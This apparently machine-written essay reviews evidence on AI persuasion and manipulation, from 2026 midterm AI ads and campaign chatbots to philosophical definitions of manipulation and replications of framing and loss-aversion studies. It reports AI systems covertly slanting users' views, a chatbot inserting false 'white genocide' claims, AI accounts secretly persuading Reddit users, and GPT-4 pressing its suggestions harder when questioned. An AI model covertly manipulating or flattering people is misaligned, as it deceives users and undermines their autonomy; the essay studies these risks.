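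The results are relevant to Sam Altman's worry that a widely used model might subtly convince people of something. A light slant on one policy does little if users rarely discuss that policy. A heavier slant is easier to notice, as in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Even the restrained chatbot in the experiment made users somewhat suspicious. Compared with the control group, they were 0.13 SD more inclined to say it was trying to persuade them and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. However, they did not send measurably fewer messages during the eight weeks, so their behaviour did not yet show a commercial downside to the slant.

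### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The growth started from a small base, since the multiple implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 in 2024. Spending on all political advertisements had passed $7 billion by late October 2026, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated ones made up less than 3% of the total.

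That share is probably too low, because AI-generated advertisements are hard to count. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) looks for them by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for AI-made images. By early September it had found at least 164, backed by just under $80 million, and it called this an undercount.

Republicans lost heavily. In Texas, a conservative group had attacked the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico with AI-generated advertisements (Tuquero, 2026, *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*). Talarico won, though he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Tadepalli argues that if AI messaging had changed minds, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed, but the polls underestimated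 Democrats by about four points in key races.

Neither the result nor the polling error can show what effect AI had, because the use of AI was tied to party. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Republicans were "going all in" on AI-generated advertisements while Democrats shunned them. Anything else that hurt Republicans in 2026 would therefore look like a failure of AI. If the advertisements raised a Republican's share of the vote from 46% to 47%, the candidate would still lose, and observers would see only the 47%.

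Polls are no better a guide, because they are also wrong when some groups answer less often than others or when pollsters misjudge who will vote. An advertisement that changed minds in September would already have affected the final polls, so it would leave no gap between the polls and the result. A four-point polling error could also hide a one-point effect in either direction. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters or districts received its AI messages. Even a clear failure of AI-generated advertisements would be little evidence about conversations with AI, which are a different form of persuasion.

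Campaigns also tried conversations by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's style and text thousands of voters at once, while recording what each voter cares about. Some people in the texting business expected the bots to transform campaigning, while others thought texting would remain limited and annoying even with AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI".

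According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS that 1.7% of the voters it targeted had replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. If the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 21 points, as the overt conversation in the UBI experiment did, the campaign would gain about 360 votes, or 0.36% of the voters it texted. If it moved only those who stayed for an hour or more, the campaign would gain about 35 to 70 votes. Both estimates are generous, because many people who answer a campaign's texts may already support the candidate, and views on UBI are easier to change than votes.

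These figures come from one campaign and measure how many people replied, not how many changed their minds. Still, they are the most direct evidence from the midterms for the argument about attention. A chatbot could be several times as persuasive as a human volunteer and still change few votes if 98% of people ignore it.

### Covert influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than political campaigns, and they have had the same tools. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

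This record supports the view that content without an audience achieves little, but it has gaps. The five operations used models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects on its own service, so the record leaves out any that escaped detection or ran on models that anyone can download. The scale also measures how far a message spreads, not whether it persuades anyone, so it would miss a message that persuaded a few important readers without spreading. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts, found by the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody has measured whether they did.

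The secret Reddit experiment by researchers in Zurich is a counterexample, because its AI accounts changed minds in a real forum. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the accounts had an attentive audience. Linch takes the long-term danger seriously but judges how persuasive present systems are more by their apparent lack of influence in the world than by the experiments.

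### Replies to this view

The stealth experiment is the strongest evidence for small effects, but it tested only one restrained approach on one policy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, where people have firmer opinions. However, they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model specifically to persuade, have it draw on biased sources, or have it promote a general political leaning across many subjects. That last approach would create more opportunities to influence people, but it would also give outside auditors more to find.

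Paying participants could have affected the results in either direction. Requiring ten conversations a week probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would, but the consent form told participants that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust in an assistant, compared with the years some people have used theirs.

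Small effects can still matter. In an election where the candidates are half a point apart, a one-point effect could change the winner if it reached enough voters, and Velez and colleagues say that effects of the size they found could matter in a close race. But this assumes that the effect would persist in a real election, and the experiments on campaign contact suggest that it often would not.

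Later elections may turn out differently as well. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements. Javaid adds that the data AI companies collected in 2026 will help them target future advertisements to very specific audiences. Better targeting would help only if tailored messages are more persuasive or people are more willing to pay attention to them.

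A more serious reply is that an assistant people already consult does not need to win their attention. The overt conversation about UBI moved support by 21 points, and a user who asks for advice on how to vote has started the same kind of conversation. In MIT Sloan's account of one study, 72 employees at the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 for a business problem, not a debate, and it often responded to questions about its suggestions by arguing harder for them.

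Political requests of this kind are rare but not negligible. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At those rates, ten million conversations would include about 575,000 on politics, policy or social issues, 51,000 on elections or voting, and 1,000 requests for a voting recommendation.

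An assistant that argued openly in all of these would reach far more willing listeners than any campaign's text messages, but it would also be conspicuous. People who had the overt conversation about UBI rated the chatbot 1.55 SD higher than a control group did for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher for bias. Velez and colleagues expect consumers to punish a company for this, but their participants had the overt conversation only once, in a survey, so nobody knows how many people would leave an assistant they rely on for other things.

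## The view that manipulation is wrong even when it fails

The stealth experiment on universal basic income barely changed people's views, which can reassure anyone who judges manipulation by its results. Others hold that the method itself is wrong, because influence that bypasses a person's reasoning fails to respect the person, whether or not it changes anything. The experiment's participants had at least agreed to take part, which customers of a company that secretly slanted its chatbot would not have done.

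In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), the interviewer asked Sunstein, a legal scholar, to define manipulation. Sunstein replied that he had worked on his book about it for 15 years, that he had two children and two dogs, and that he didn't know how he would cope if people disliked the book. Then he pointed out that he had just committed an act of manipulation. He was joking, and presumably nobody fell for it. A serious plea of that kind would try to make listeners judge the book by their sympathy for him instead of by its quality.

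### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "process harm" for damage done by the method of persuasion and "outcome harm" for damage done by what the person goes on to believe or do. Either can occur without the other. If an AI system gave someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and the person then developed an eating disorder, that would be an outcome harm without a process harm. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) mentions the opposite case, in which manipulation leads someone to buy a car they end up enjoying.

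The usual explanation of process harm is that manipulation damages autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that online manipulation can cost people money, but see its challenge to autonomy as a "deeper, more insidious harm". This explains what is wrong with manipulation that affects someone's thinking, even if they end up choosing well, but not what is wrong with manipulation that fails completely. For example, a shopper who knows that a website's countdown restarts every night will compare prices as usual, with no loss of autonomy.

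An argument from respect fits the shopper's case better. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Claudia Mills, who wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". On this view, whoever installed the countdown wronged the shopper by treating them as a device to operate, even though the countdown did not work. The idea draws on Kant, who held that people must not treat one another merely as means. Noggle warns against following Kant too closely, since Kant's idea of a rational person could rule out any appeal to emotion.

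Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, the lives saved can outweigh the wrong. A common view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Marcia Baron defends a looser version, in which some manipulation, such as misdirection in a game, may not be wrong at all.

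### Coercion, deception, nudging and manipulation

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes coercion as the threat or use of force, and notes that it is usually open. A thief who demands your money or your life is not trying to fool you. Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, and it does not require a lie. One of Sunstein's examples is a seller who truthfully says that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, while knowing that it will need plenty within six months. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, whereas Sunstein treats the two as related but distinct.

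A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive change to how a choice is presented, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. A nudge that only makes information easier to understand is fairly easy to defend against that charge, but one that relies on a bias people don't notice is harder to defend.

Manipulation itself is difficult to define. On a literal reading, "bypassing reason" covers little beyond hypnosis and an imaginary kind of subliminal advertising that really worked. If it includes every non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview becomes manipulation. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, started from everyday cases, observing that people who would never assault or steal from one another often manipulate their friends and loved ones. The main definitions differ in what they look for:

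| Source | An influence is manipulative if | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware | A guilt trip that its target recognises |
| Noggle | it is an attempt to make beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them, such as truth for beliefs | Nagging that creates no false belief or misplaced feeling |
| Sunstein | it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation | A vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages |
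| El-Sayed and colleagues | it exploits biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade decisions | A fitness coach who mixes sound evidence with body shaming |

Noggle has since tried to include nagging by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to nagging against their better judgement makes a mistake in choosing, even if they believe nothing false. But this definition fits failed manipulation less easily than his 1996 account, which covers attempts. A failed attempt induces no mistake, so something else would have to make it wrong.

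AI raises the question of whether a manipulator must intend to manipulate. In 2015 Sunstein limited the term to intentional acts. El-Sayed and colleagues instead ask how a system's outputs are likely to affect people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. It could end up using tactics that would be manipulation if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk addresses this by defining manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method shows people real reasons. A firm that trained a model to persuade and never checked how it did so would fit this definition.

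### Four test cases

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Suppose a doctor quotes only the survival rate to get the patient to agree. On the hidden-influence account, this is manipulation if the patient doesn't notice the wording's effect. On Noggle's 1996 account, it depends on what the doctor believes and intends. She isn't manipulating the patient if she believes the mortality figure would frighten the patient more than the danger deserves, because she is trying to make the patient's feelings fit the facts better.

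Some defenders of nudges reply that the doctor has to use some wording, and must put one figure first even if she gives both. They infer that choosing the wording deliberately is not manipulative. The encyclopedia entry gives an analogy against this inference. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

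The subway example shows that the fact that influence is unavoidable does not excuse every deliberate use of it, but the example does not resolve the doctor's case. The rival clearly wanted to stay on the train, whereas a patient whose choice reverses with the wording, as the students' choices did in the disease problem, may have no settled preference for the doctor to override. This makes framing harder to classify than lying, because there is no neutral description to compare it with. Giving both figures partly helps, because the patient can then at least notice the difference.

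Sunstein distinguishes framing from manipulation. He thinks a government probably does not manipulate people by telling them what they will lose if they don't save energy, because they can still weigh the overall effects. But he thinks it is reasonable to say that banks manipulated customers by urging them not to "lose" costly overdraft protection. The banks' wording was more alarming, but the clearest difference between the two cases is who benefited, which his definition of manipulation does not mention.

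A true but frightening warning can also mislead. Sunstein imagines officials who say that failing to do something will triple a person's risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He calls this mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves lives. Noggle's 1996 account also implies that the warning is manipulative if the officials know the fear will be out of proportion to the danger. A graphic picture of a smoker's illness is different, because the danger is large and anyone can see what the picture is for. El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering among manipulative strategies but accept that good decisions take relevant emotions into account. Readers still have to judge which fears are relevant, so the definition leaves most of the question unsettled.

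Whether a one-sided set of accurate facts is manipulative depends largely on what the audience takes the speaker to be. A campaign leaflet leaves out the other side's case, but its readers know that campaigns want votes, so little is hidden from them. If the same facts came from an assistant that people believed to be neutral, they would think they had heard the main considerations. The hidden-influence account therefore treats the two cases differently. Noggle's 1996 account could condemn either the leaflet or the assistant if it fixed people's attention on minor points, since attention can also fail to meet its norm.

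The false deadline counts as manipulation under all four definitions, at least when the buyer believes it. It might not under a literal "bypassing" test, since a lie can leave the buyer's reasoning intact. The definitions differ most in cases where every statement is true. These cases matter for AI because the most effective systems in the experiments persuaded mainly by supplying information.

### Whether only harmful results justify intervention

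Welfarists, who judge acts by how people's lives go, see nothing wrong with manipulation in itself. Sunstein says a welfarist should celebrate a hypothetical manipulator who knows everything, makes no mistakes and cares only about the welfare of the person being manipulated. A practical argument for looking only at results is that manipulation is so common in advertising, politics and family life, and so often harmless, that the burden of policing it would usually outweigh the benefit. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach, since its ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

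Several philosophers also doubt that the method itself is wrong. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is often benign and even valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen denies that it is typically bad, because people use it to get past awkwardness and calm each other's insecurities. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, and a countdown that fools nobody does not obviously infringe one. Given these dissenters, El-Sayed and colleagues' claim of "widespread consensus" against process harm is too strong. But part of the disagreement is about the word, since Cohen applies "manipulation" to many acts that others would call tact.

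The best reply to the welfarists is that their ideal manipulator does not exist. Real manipulators seldom know what is good for each person, and anyone who cared about that could usually try honest persuasion first. Results are also hard to foresee. El-Sayed and colleagues note that an AI system that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can examine a model's methods before release, but many of the results appear only afterwards.

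The argument from respect does not show that failed manipulation should be illegal. A legislature needs a strong justification to ban a form of speech, and harm is the most obvious one. A developer punishes nobody by deciding how its own model should talk, so the argument may be reason enough to rule out attempts at manipulation.

### Whether persuasion by checkable facts is legitimate

Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to avoid that process. By this standard, whether something is manipulation does not depend on how well it works. A doctor who convinced every smoker to quit by explaining the evidence would not have manipulated any of them. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a standard view in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason. On this view,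 much of what makes AI more persuasive than humans would be permissible.

In the contest with debaters, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed. Over 14 minutes, that gave participants about 23 seconds to check each claim, even if they spent no time reading or replying. Participants were also poor at telling when their partner's claims were false. Although they could in principle inspect the reasons they were given, they mostly had to take them on trust.

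El-Sayed and colleagues write in a note that arguments in a language or technical vocabulary the listener cannot understand are "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". Many plain claims made at once are easier to understand, but they may defeat reasoning in a similar way if the listener responds to their number because there is no time to judge their quality.

Defenders of fact-heavy persuasion can answer that people accept claims they haven't checked whenever they see a doctor or read a newspaper. Someone who can't check 37 claims during a conversation can still look up the three that matter most before voting. This answer is good when the claims are accurate and fairly chosen, because trust then leads people roughly where checking would have, but poor when a system invents claims or selects them only for their effect. So the legitimacy of a fact-heavy persuader depends less on whether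 its claims can be checked than on whether somebody has checked them and looked at what it left out.

### Counting tactics and counting changed minds

Because process harm and outcome harm can occur separately, no single score can measure both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two measures. It counts how often a model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm, and measures changes in what people believe and do, as a proxy for outcome harm. In these experiments at Google DeepMind, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behavior changed.

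Both measures are rough proxies for manipulation. A tally of appeals to fear may include accurate warnings, and a count of such cues may miss a system that misleads people with selected facts. People may also change their minds for good reasons, so Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. To detect manipulation by omission, researchers would have to compare the model's output with the relevant facts it left out.

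## Whether laboratory framing effects hold across countries and tasks

A doctor who quotes only a survival rate and an AI system that searches for the most effective wording would both be relying on framing to change what people choose. The classic evidence for framing effects came from questionnaires answered by students and academics around 1980, and many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 such findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, and only 15 produced a clear effect in the original direction. Framing effects have replicated more reliably, though they are usually smaller than in the original studies.

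### The disease problem in 47 countries

The first Many Labs project (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*) tested the disease problem on 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 of them American. Describing outcomes as lives saved again made people more likely to choose the sure programme. The effect was 0.60 SD, about half the original, which means a gap between the two wordings of a little under 30 percentage points instead of 50. It was clear in 31 of the 36 samples when each was analysed separately, and it varied between samples no more than chance would explain.

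Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 88,181 people in 47 countries the same question between March and May 2020. The odds of choosing the sure programme were about three and a half times as high when the wording was about lives saved rather than deaths. They estimated the effect at 0.69 SD and concluded that it was larger than in normal times. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because they and the Many Labs team used different methods to convert choices between two options into SDs. Rachev and colleagues' method gives about 0.65 SD for the Many Labs result. Among men, the effect was no larger than before the pandemic.

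The team had expected an increase because, according to one theory of emotion, anxious people pay more attention to context, including wording. Participants who were more stressed or more worried about the virus did respond more to the wording. But a person one standard deviation above average in stress or worry showed a framing effect only a few per cent larger, a difference that only a very large sample could detect. The team did not manipulate participants' emotions, so the link may not be causal. Such a small difference gives little support to the idea that a frightened public is much easier to sway by rewording.

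Unlike the Many Labs team, Rachev and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied between countries, and national income did not explain the variation. About 7,000 participants said they already knew the problem, and the wording affected them roughly a fifth less. The sample was far from representative. The team recruited through social media, 73% of participants were women, and 18,444 participants came from Finland but only 100 from New Zealand.

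By contrast, in a smaller study of choices about money during crises, most students chose the safe option whether it was framed as a gain or a loss. For *How does decision-making change during challenging times?*, Cicerale, Blanzieri and Sacco (2022) questioned 450 Italian students in three groups, one after the 2015 Paris attacks and two during the pandemic. In one question, students imagined receiving €4,000 and then chose between a sure gain of €2,000 and an even chance of gaining €4,000 or nothing. In another, they imagined receiving €8,000 and chose between a sure loss of €2,000 and an even chance of losing €4,000 or nothing. Either way, the final outcomes were the same: €6,000 for certain, or an even chance of €4,000 or €8,000. Depending on the group, 74% to 77% took the sure option when it was a gain, and 57% to 68% took it when it was a loss. The wording therefore made some difference,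 but students' choices did not correlate with how worried they were.

### Prospect theory's original questions

The disease problem is a single question, and people might make unusual choices about life and death. The case for prospect theory rests more on a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, which used hypothetical choices about money and put each question to at most 141 people. Ruggeri and colleagues gave 17 of the 1979 paper's 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the sums of money to suit current local incomes (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020).

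Of the 17 questions, 16 had shown a clear preference in 1979. When the team pooled the countries, 15 of those 16 produced a majority on the same side as before. The theory depends more on contrasts between pairs of questions, and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated. Within individual countries, 81% of the results for single questions were significant in the original direction, but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

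The framing effect replicated in all 19 countries. The weakest finding was the reflection effect, the tendency to prefer the safer option among gains and the riskier one among losses. Three contrasts that tested it failed to replicate in some countries, and one of the three replicated in only 16% of countries. In that contrast, people had no clear preference among the gains, so there was no preference to reverse among the losses.

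These results describe groups. Ruggeri and colleagues calculated that prospect theory could account for 91% of individual choices, but expected utility theory could also account for 44%, leaving 47% that only prospect theory explains. People most often showed five prospect-theory patterns that conflict with expected utility theory, compared with two in an earlier one-country replication by Millroth and colleagues. A wording that moves a majority therefore leaves many people choosing as they would have anyway. Ruggeri and colleagues' sample was also young and educated, with a median age of 29 and two-thirds holding university degrees.

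### Money problems that replicated, and some that didn't

Mental accounting is the habit of sorting money into separate budgets, so that people treat a dollar lost from one differently from a dollar lost from another. It produces framing effects closer to ordinary shopping. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated 17 problems from a famous review of the subject, with about 500 American online participants answering each. Reviewers had approved the methods before the data came in. The evidence supported 11 of the original findings, was mixed for three and did not support the other three. Four of the comparisons show how differently a "replication" can turn out:

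| Choice | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Take a sure gain of $100 over an even chance of $200 | 72% | 84% |
| Take a sure loss of $100 over an even chance of losing $200 | 36% | 44% |
| Buy a theatre ticket after losing $10 in cash | 88% | 90% |
| Buy another ticket after losing a $10 ticket | 46% | 77% |
| Travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator | 68% | 11% |
| Travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $125 calculator | 29% | 7% |
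| Accept an even bet of $9 after winning $30 | 70% | 28% |
| Accept an even bet of $9 after losing $30 | 40% | 17% |

The contrast between gains and losses was as large as ever, and the theatre effect survived at about a third of its former size. The calculator problem also comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, but its effect fell from 39 percentage points to 4. Klein and colleagues had earlier found a larger effect when they gave a version of this problem to 7,228 people. In that replication, 49% would go to another branch for a discount on a cheap item and 32% for a discount on a costly one. The likeliest reason the two replications differ is that $5 now buys much less than it did in 1981, so hardly anyone in the later study thought the trip worthwhile, whatever the item's price.

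Li and Feldman also tested a sales technique that the original review had only predicted would work. They described a music subscription as costing either $100 a year or "merely 27 cents a day", nearly the same price. On a 100-point scale of attractiveness, the daily price scored 44.5 and the yearly price 26.0. The wording had a large effect on ratings, though nobody had to buy the subscription.

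Mental accounting also appears to hold outside the United States. In *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, Priolo, Stablum and colleagues (2026) report that every scenario they tested replicated in the pooled sample of 5,589 participants, and that 133 of 147 effects replicated within single countries. Effects found in richer countries may be weaker in poorer ones.

### The dispute over loss aversion

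None of this settles whether losses weigh more than gains. The questions in the 19-country study mostly compared gains with gains or losses with losses, and in such choices the loss-aversion multiplier cancels out, as it does in the disease problem. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's announcement of the study, *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, could easily lead readers to think the study settled the question.

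In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) argued that psychologists kept believing in loss aversion despite contrary evidence, and that whether losses or gains matter more depends on the context. Gal was blunter in *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy* (Scientific American), which denied that people have any general bias towards avoiding losses. As evidence, Gal wrote that price rises do not affect shoppers more than price cuts, and that loss-framed messages persuade no better than gain-framed ones.

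They argue in part that the usual experiments don't separate loss aversion from inertia. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 may weigh the possible loss more heavily than the gain, or may prefer to leave things as they are, since refusing the bet means doing nothing. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by making people choose between two bets, so that doing nothing isn't an option.

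Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their broader message worthwhile. Higgins and Liberman (2018), in a reply also titled *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argued that the present state of affairs is not always a neutral reference point, and that people may compare an outcome with several reference points at once. For example, an employee who expected a $2,000 bonus and receives $1,000 has gained compared with last month but lost compared with what they expected.

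Mrkva and colleagues (2020) defended loss aversion by studying what makes it stronger or weaker, since theories that attribute it to emotion, inertia or ownership make different predictions about this. Across five samples with 17,720 people, those who knew more about a subject were less loss averse, though still loss averse to some degree. For example, car buyers who understood fuel economy showed less loss aversion about fuel economy but not about comfort. If this is right, loss-framed descriptions should have the most influence on people who have not yet worked out what they want.

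Estimates of the multiplier depend on how researchers pool the evidence. Brown, Imai and colleagues averaged published estimates and got 1.955. In *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reanalyzed the choices in 19 data sets and got 1.31, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 1.53. If utility is linear in money, a person with a multiplier of 1.955 would want a possible win of about $196 to accept an even chance of losing $100, while a person with a multiplier of 1.31 would want $131.

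Loss aversion also depends on the stakes and the design of the experiment. Harinck and colleagues found in 2007 that when people rated how it would feel to win or lose small sums, gains outweighed losses. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart reported that loss aversion appeared when an experiment offered a wider range of gains than losses, vanished when the ranges were equal and reversed when losses had the wider range. André and de Langhe replied in 2021 that the groups had faced different gambles, and that the reversal disappeared when they compared responses to the same gambles. On balance, people do seem to be loss averse about sizeable gambles, but someone designing a message cannot assume that a loss will count twice as much as an equal gain.

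### Rival explanations of framing

Researchers disagree about why framing works even where the effect is clear, and the explanation affects when it should work again. Prospect theory assumes that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel argued that most people read it as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure programme is then better than the gamble in the first wording and worse in the second, so switching between them is sensible. When Mandel added "exactly", the framing effect vanished.

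Chick, Reyna and Corbin tested this explanation in 2016. They used examples and quizzes to teach participants that saving 200 of 600 people meant the other 400 would die. Participants who understood this still showed a strong framing effect. Ambiguous numbers can produce framing effects, but the effects also occur without them.

Reyna and Brainerd instead propose that people reduce the options to their gist. The first wording becomes a choice between saving some people for certain and perhaps saving none, and the second a choice between some people dying for certain and perhaps none dying. Their theory predicts that deleting the words about nobody being saved or nobody dying will weaken the framing effect. Prospect theory predicts no change, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to the gamble's worth. In experiments, the effect largely disappears when those words are deleted, which is hard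 to reconcile with prospect theory's value function.

In 2006 Sher and McKenzie made an earlier version of Flusberg and colleagues' argument that wordings with the same literal content can imply different things. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably guess that it was. Similarly, an official who says that a programme will save 200 people may sound as if she is recommending it. Such guesses are often correct in everyday life, but they are mistaken in an experiment because the researchers chose the wording at random. If this account is right, framing should work best for speakers whom the audience trusts, and a campaign that people regard as hostile may gain little from it.

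The economist Ryan Oprea raised a broader doubt in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, published in 2024. In one example, ten of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. A lottery pays the contents of one box chosen at random, while what Oprea called a mirror pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who does the arithmetic should value it at exactly $2.50. Participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, much as they did with lotteries, and even behaved as if they were loss averse. Oprea concluded that these patterns mainly reflect the difficulty of working out what an option is worth, rather than feelings about risk.

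Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu objected in a 2025 comment that most participants had made mistakes on comprehension questions. Participants who made none treated mirrors and lotteries differently. Confusion about the experiment therefore probably explains some of Oprea's result. But people reading about insurance or pensions are often confused too, and if their confusion produces the same errors, clearer presentation should reduce them.

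### Described and experienced risks

Participants in all of these experiments were told the probabilities, whereas in daily life people often learn about a risk from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev offered students a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Among those who read a description of the options, 36% took the gamble. The others had to learn the odds by clicking two buttons to see sample outcomes, as often as they liked, and 88% of them took it.

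People who read the odds gave the unlikely bad outcome too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, while those who learned the odds by sampling gave it too little. Students typically clicked about 15 times, or about seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig reviewed more than 70,000 such choices in 2018 and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between reading and sampling, though some of it remained when people saw enough outcomes.

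The gap matters for warnings about rare losses. With a 1% chance of flooding each year, 82% of people who have lived beside a river for 20 years will never have seen a flood there. They will weigh a leaflet's description of the danger against their own experience, which experiments on described risks leave out.

### From a large sample to a large population

If the 88,181 participants were a random sample, the margin of error on the disease problem's framing effect would be under one percentage point. This makes the estimate precise, but it applies to people who read a short problem and must pick one of two options. A larger sample would not make it an estimate of a campaign's effect, because a campaign's audience is free to do neither of the things it mentions.

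The choices were also hypothetical, and the pandemic study offers a rough check on how well such choices match behaviour. Rachev and colleagues asked participants whether they had done everything they could to reduce the spread of the coronavirus. Those who said they had were no more likely than others to choose the sure programme, and the wording affected them no differently. The measure of behaviour was a single self-report question, and choosing a programme for 600 strangers differs from staying at home, though it also differs from most other things a campaign might want people to do.

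## Whether loss, fear and framing move large populations

In tests, the loss-framed and frightening messages that public campaigns use have mostly had small effects on what people do or intend to do, although loss-framed messages reliably make people more anxious.

### Loss-framed health messages

The largest test of loss framing in health advice is *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, by Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022). Between April and September 2020, the team showed 15,929 people in 84 countries four recommendations based on World Health Organization advice: stay at home, avoid unnecessary shops, wear a mask in public and isolate after exposure to the virus. Some participants read that there was much to gain, because following the advice could protect them and others. The rest read that there was much to lose, because ignoring it could endanger them and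 others. Each message came in three versions, so the result would not depend on one wording.

| Outcome | Loss-framed minus gain-framed | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to follow the advice (1–7) | +0.03 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals (1–7) | +0.01 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Support for stronger government measures (1–7) | +0.04 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) |
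| Share wanting more information | −1.2 percentage points | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Anxiety (1–5) | +0.28 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |

Only anxiety changed noticeably. The difference in anxiety between the two wordings was nearly one and a half times the difference between people who reported personal exposure to COVID-19 and people who did not. It appeared under all 162 methods of analysis the team tried.

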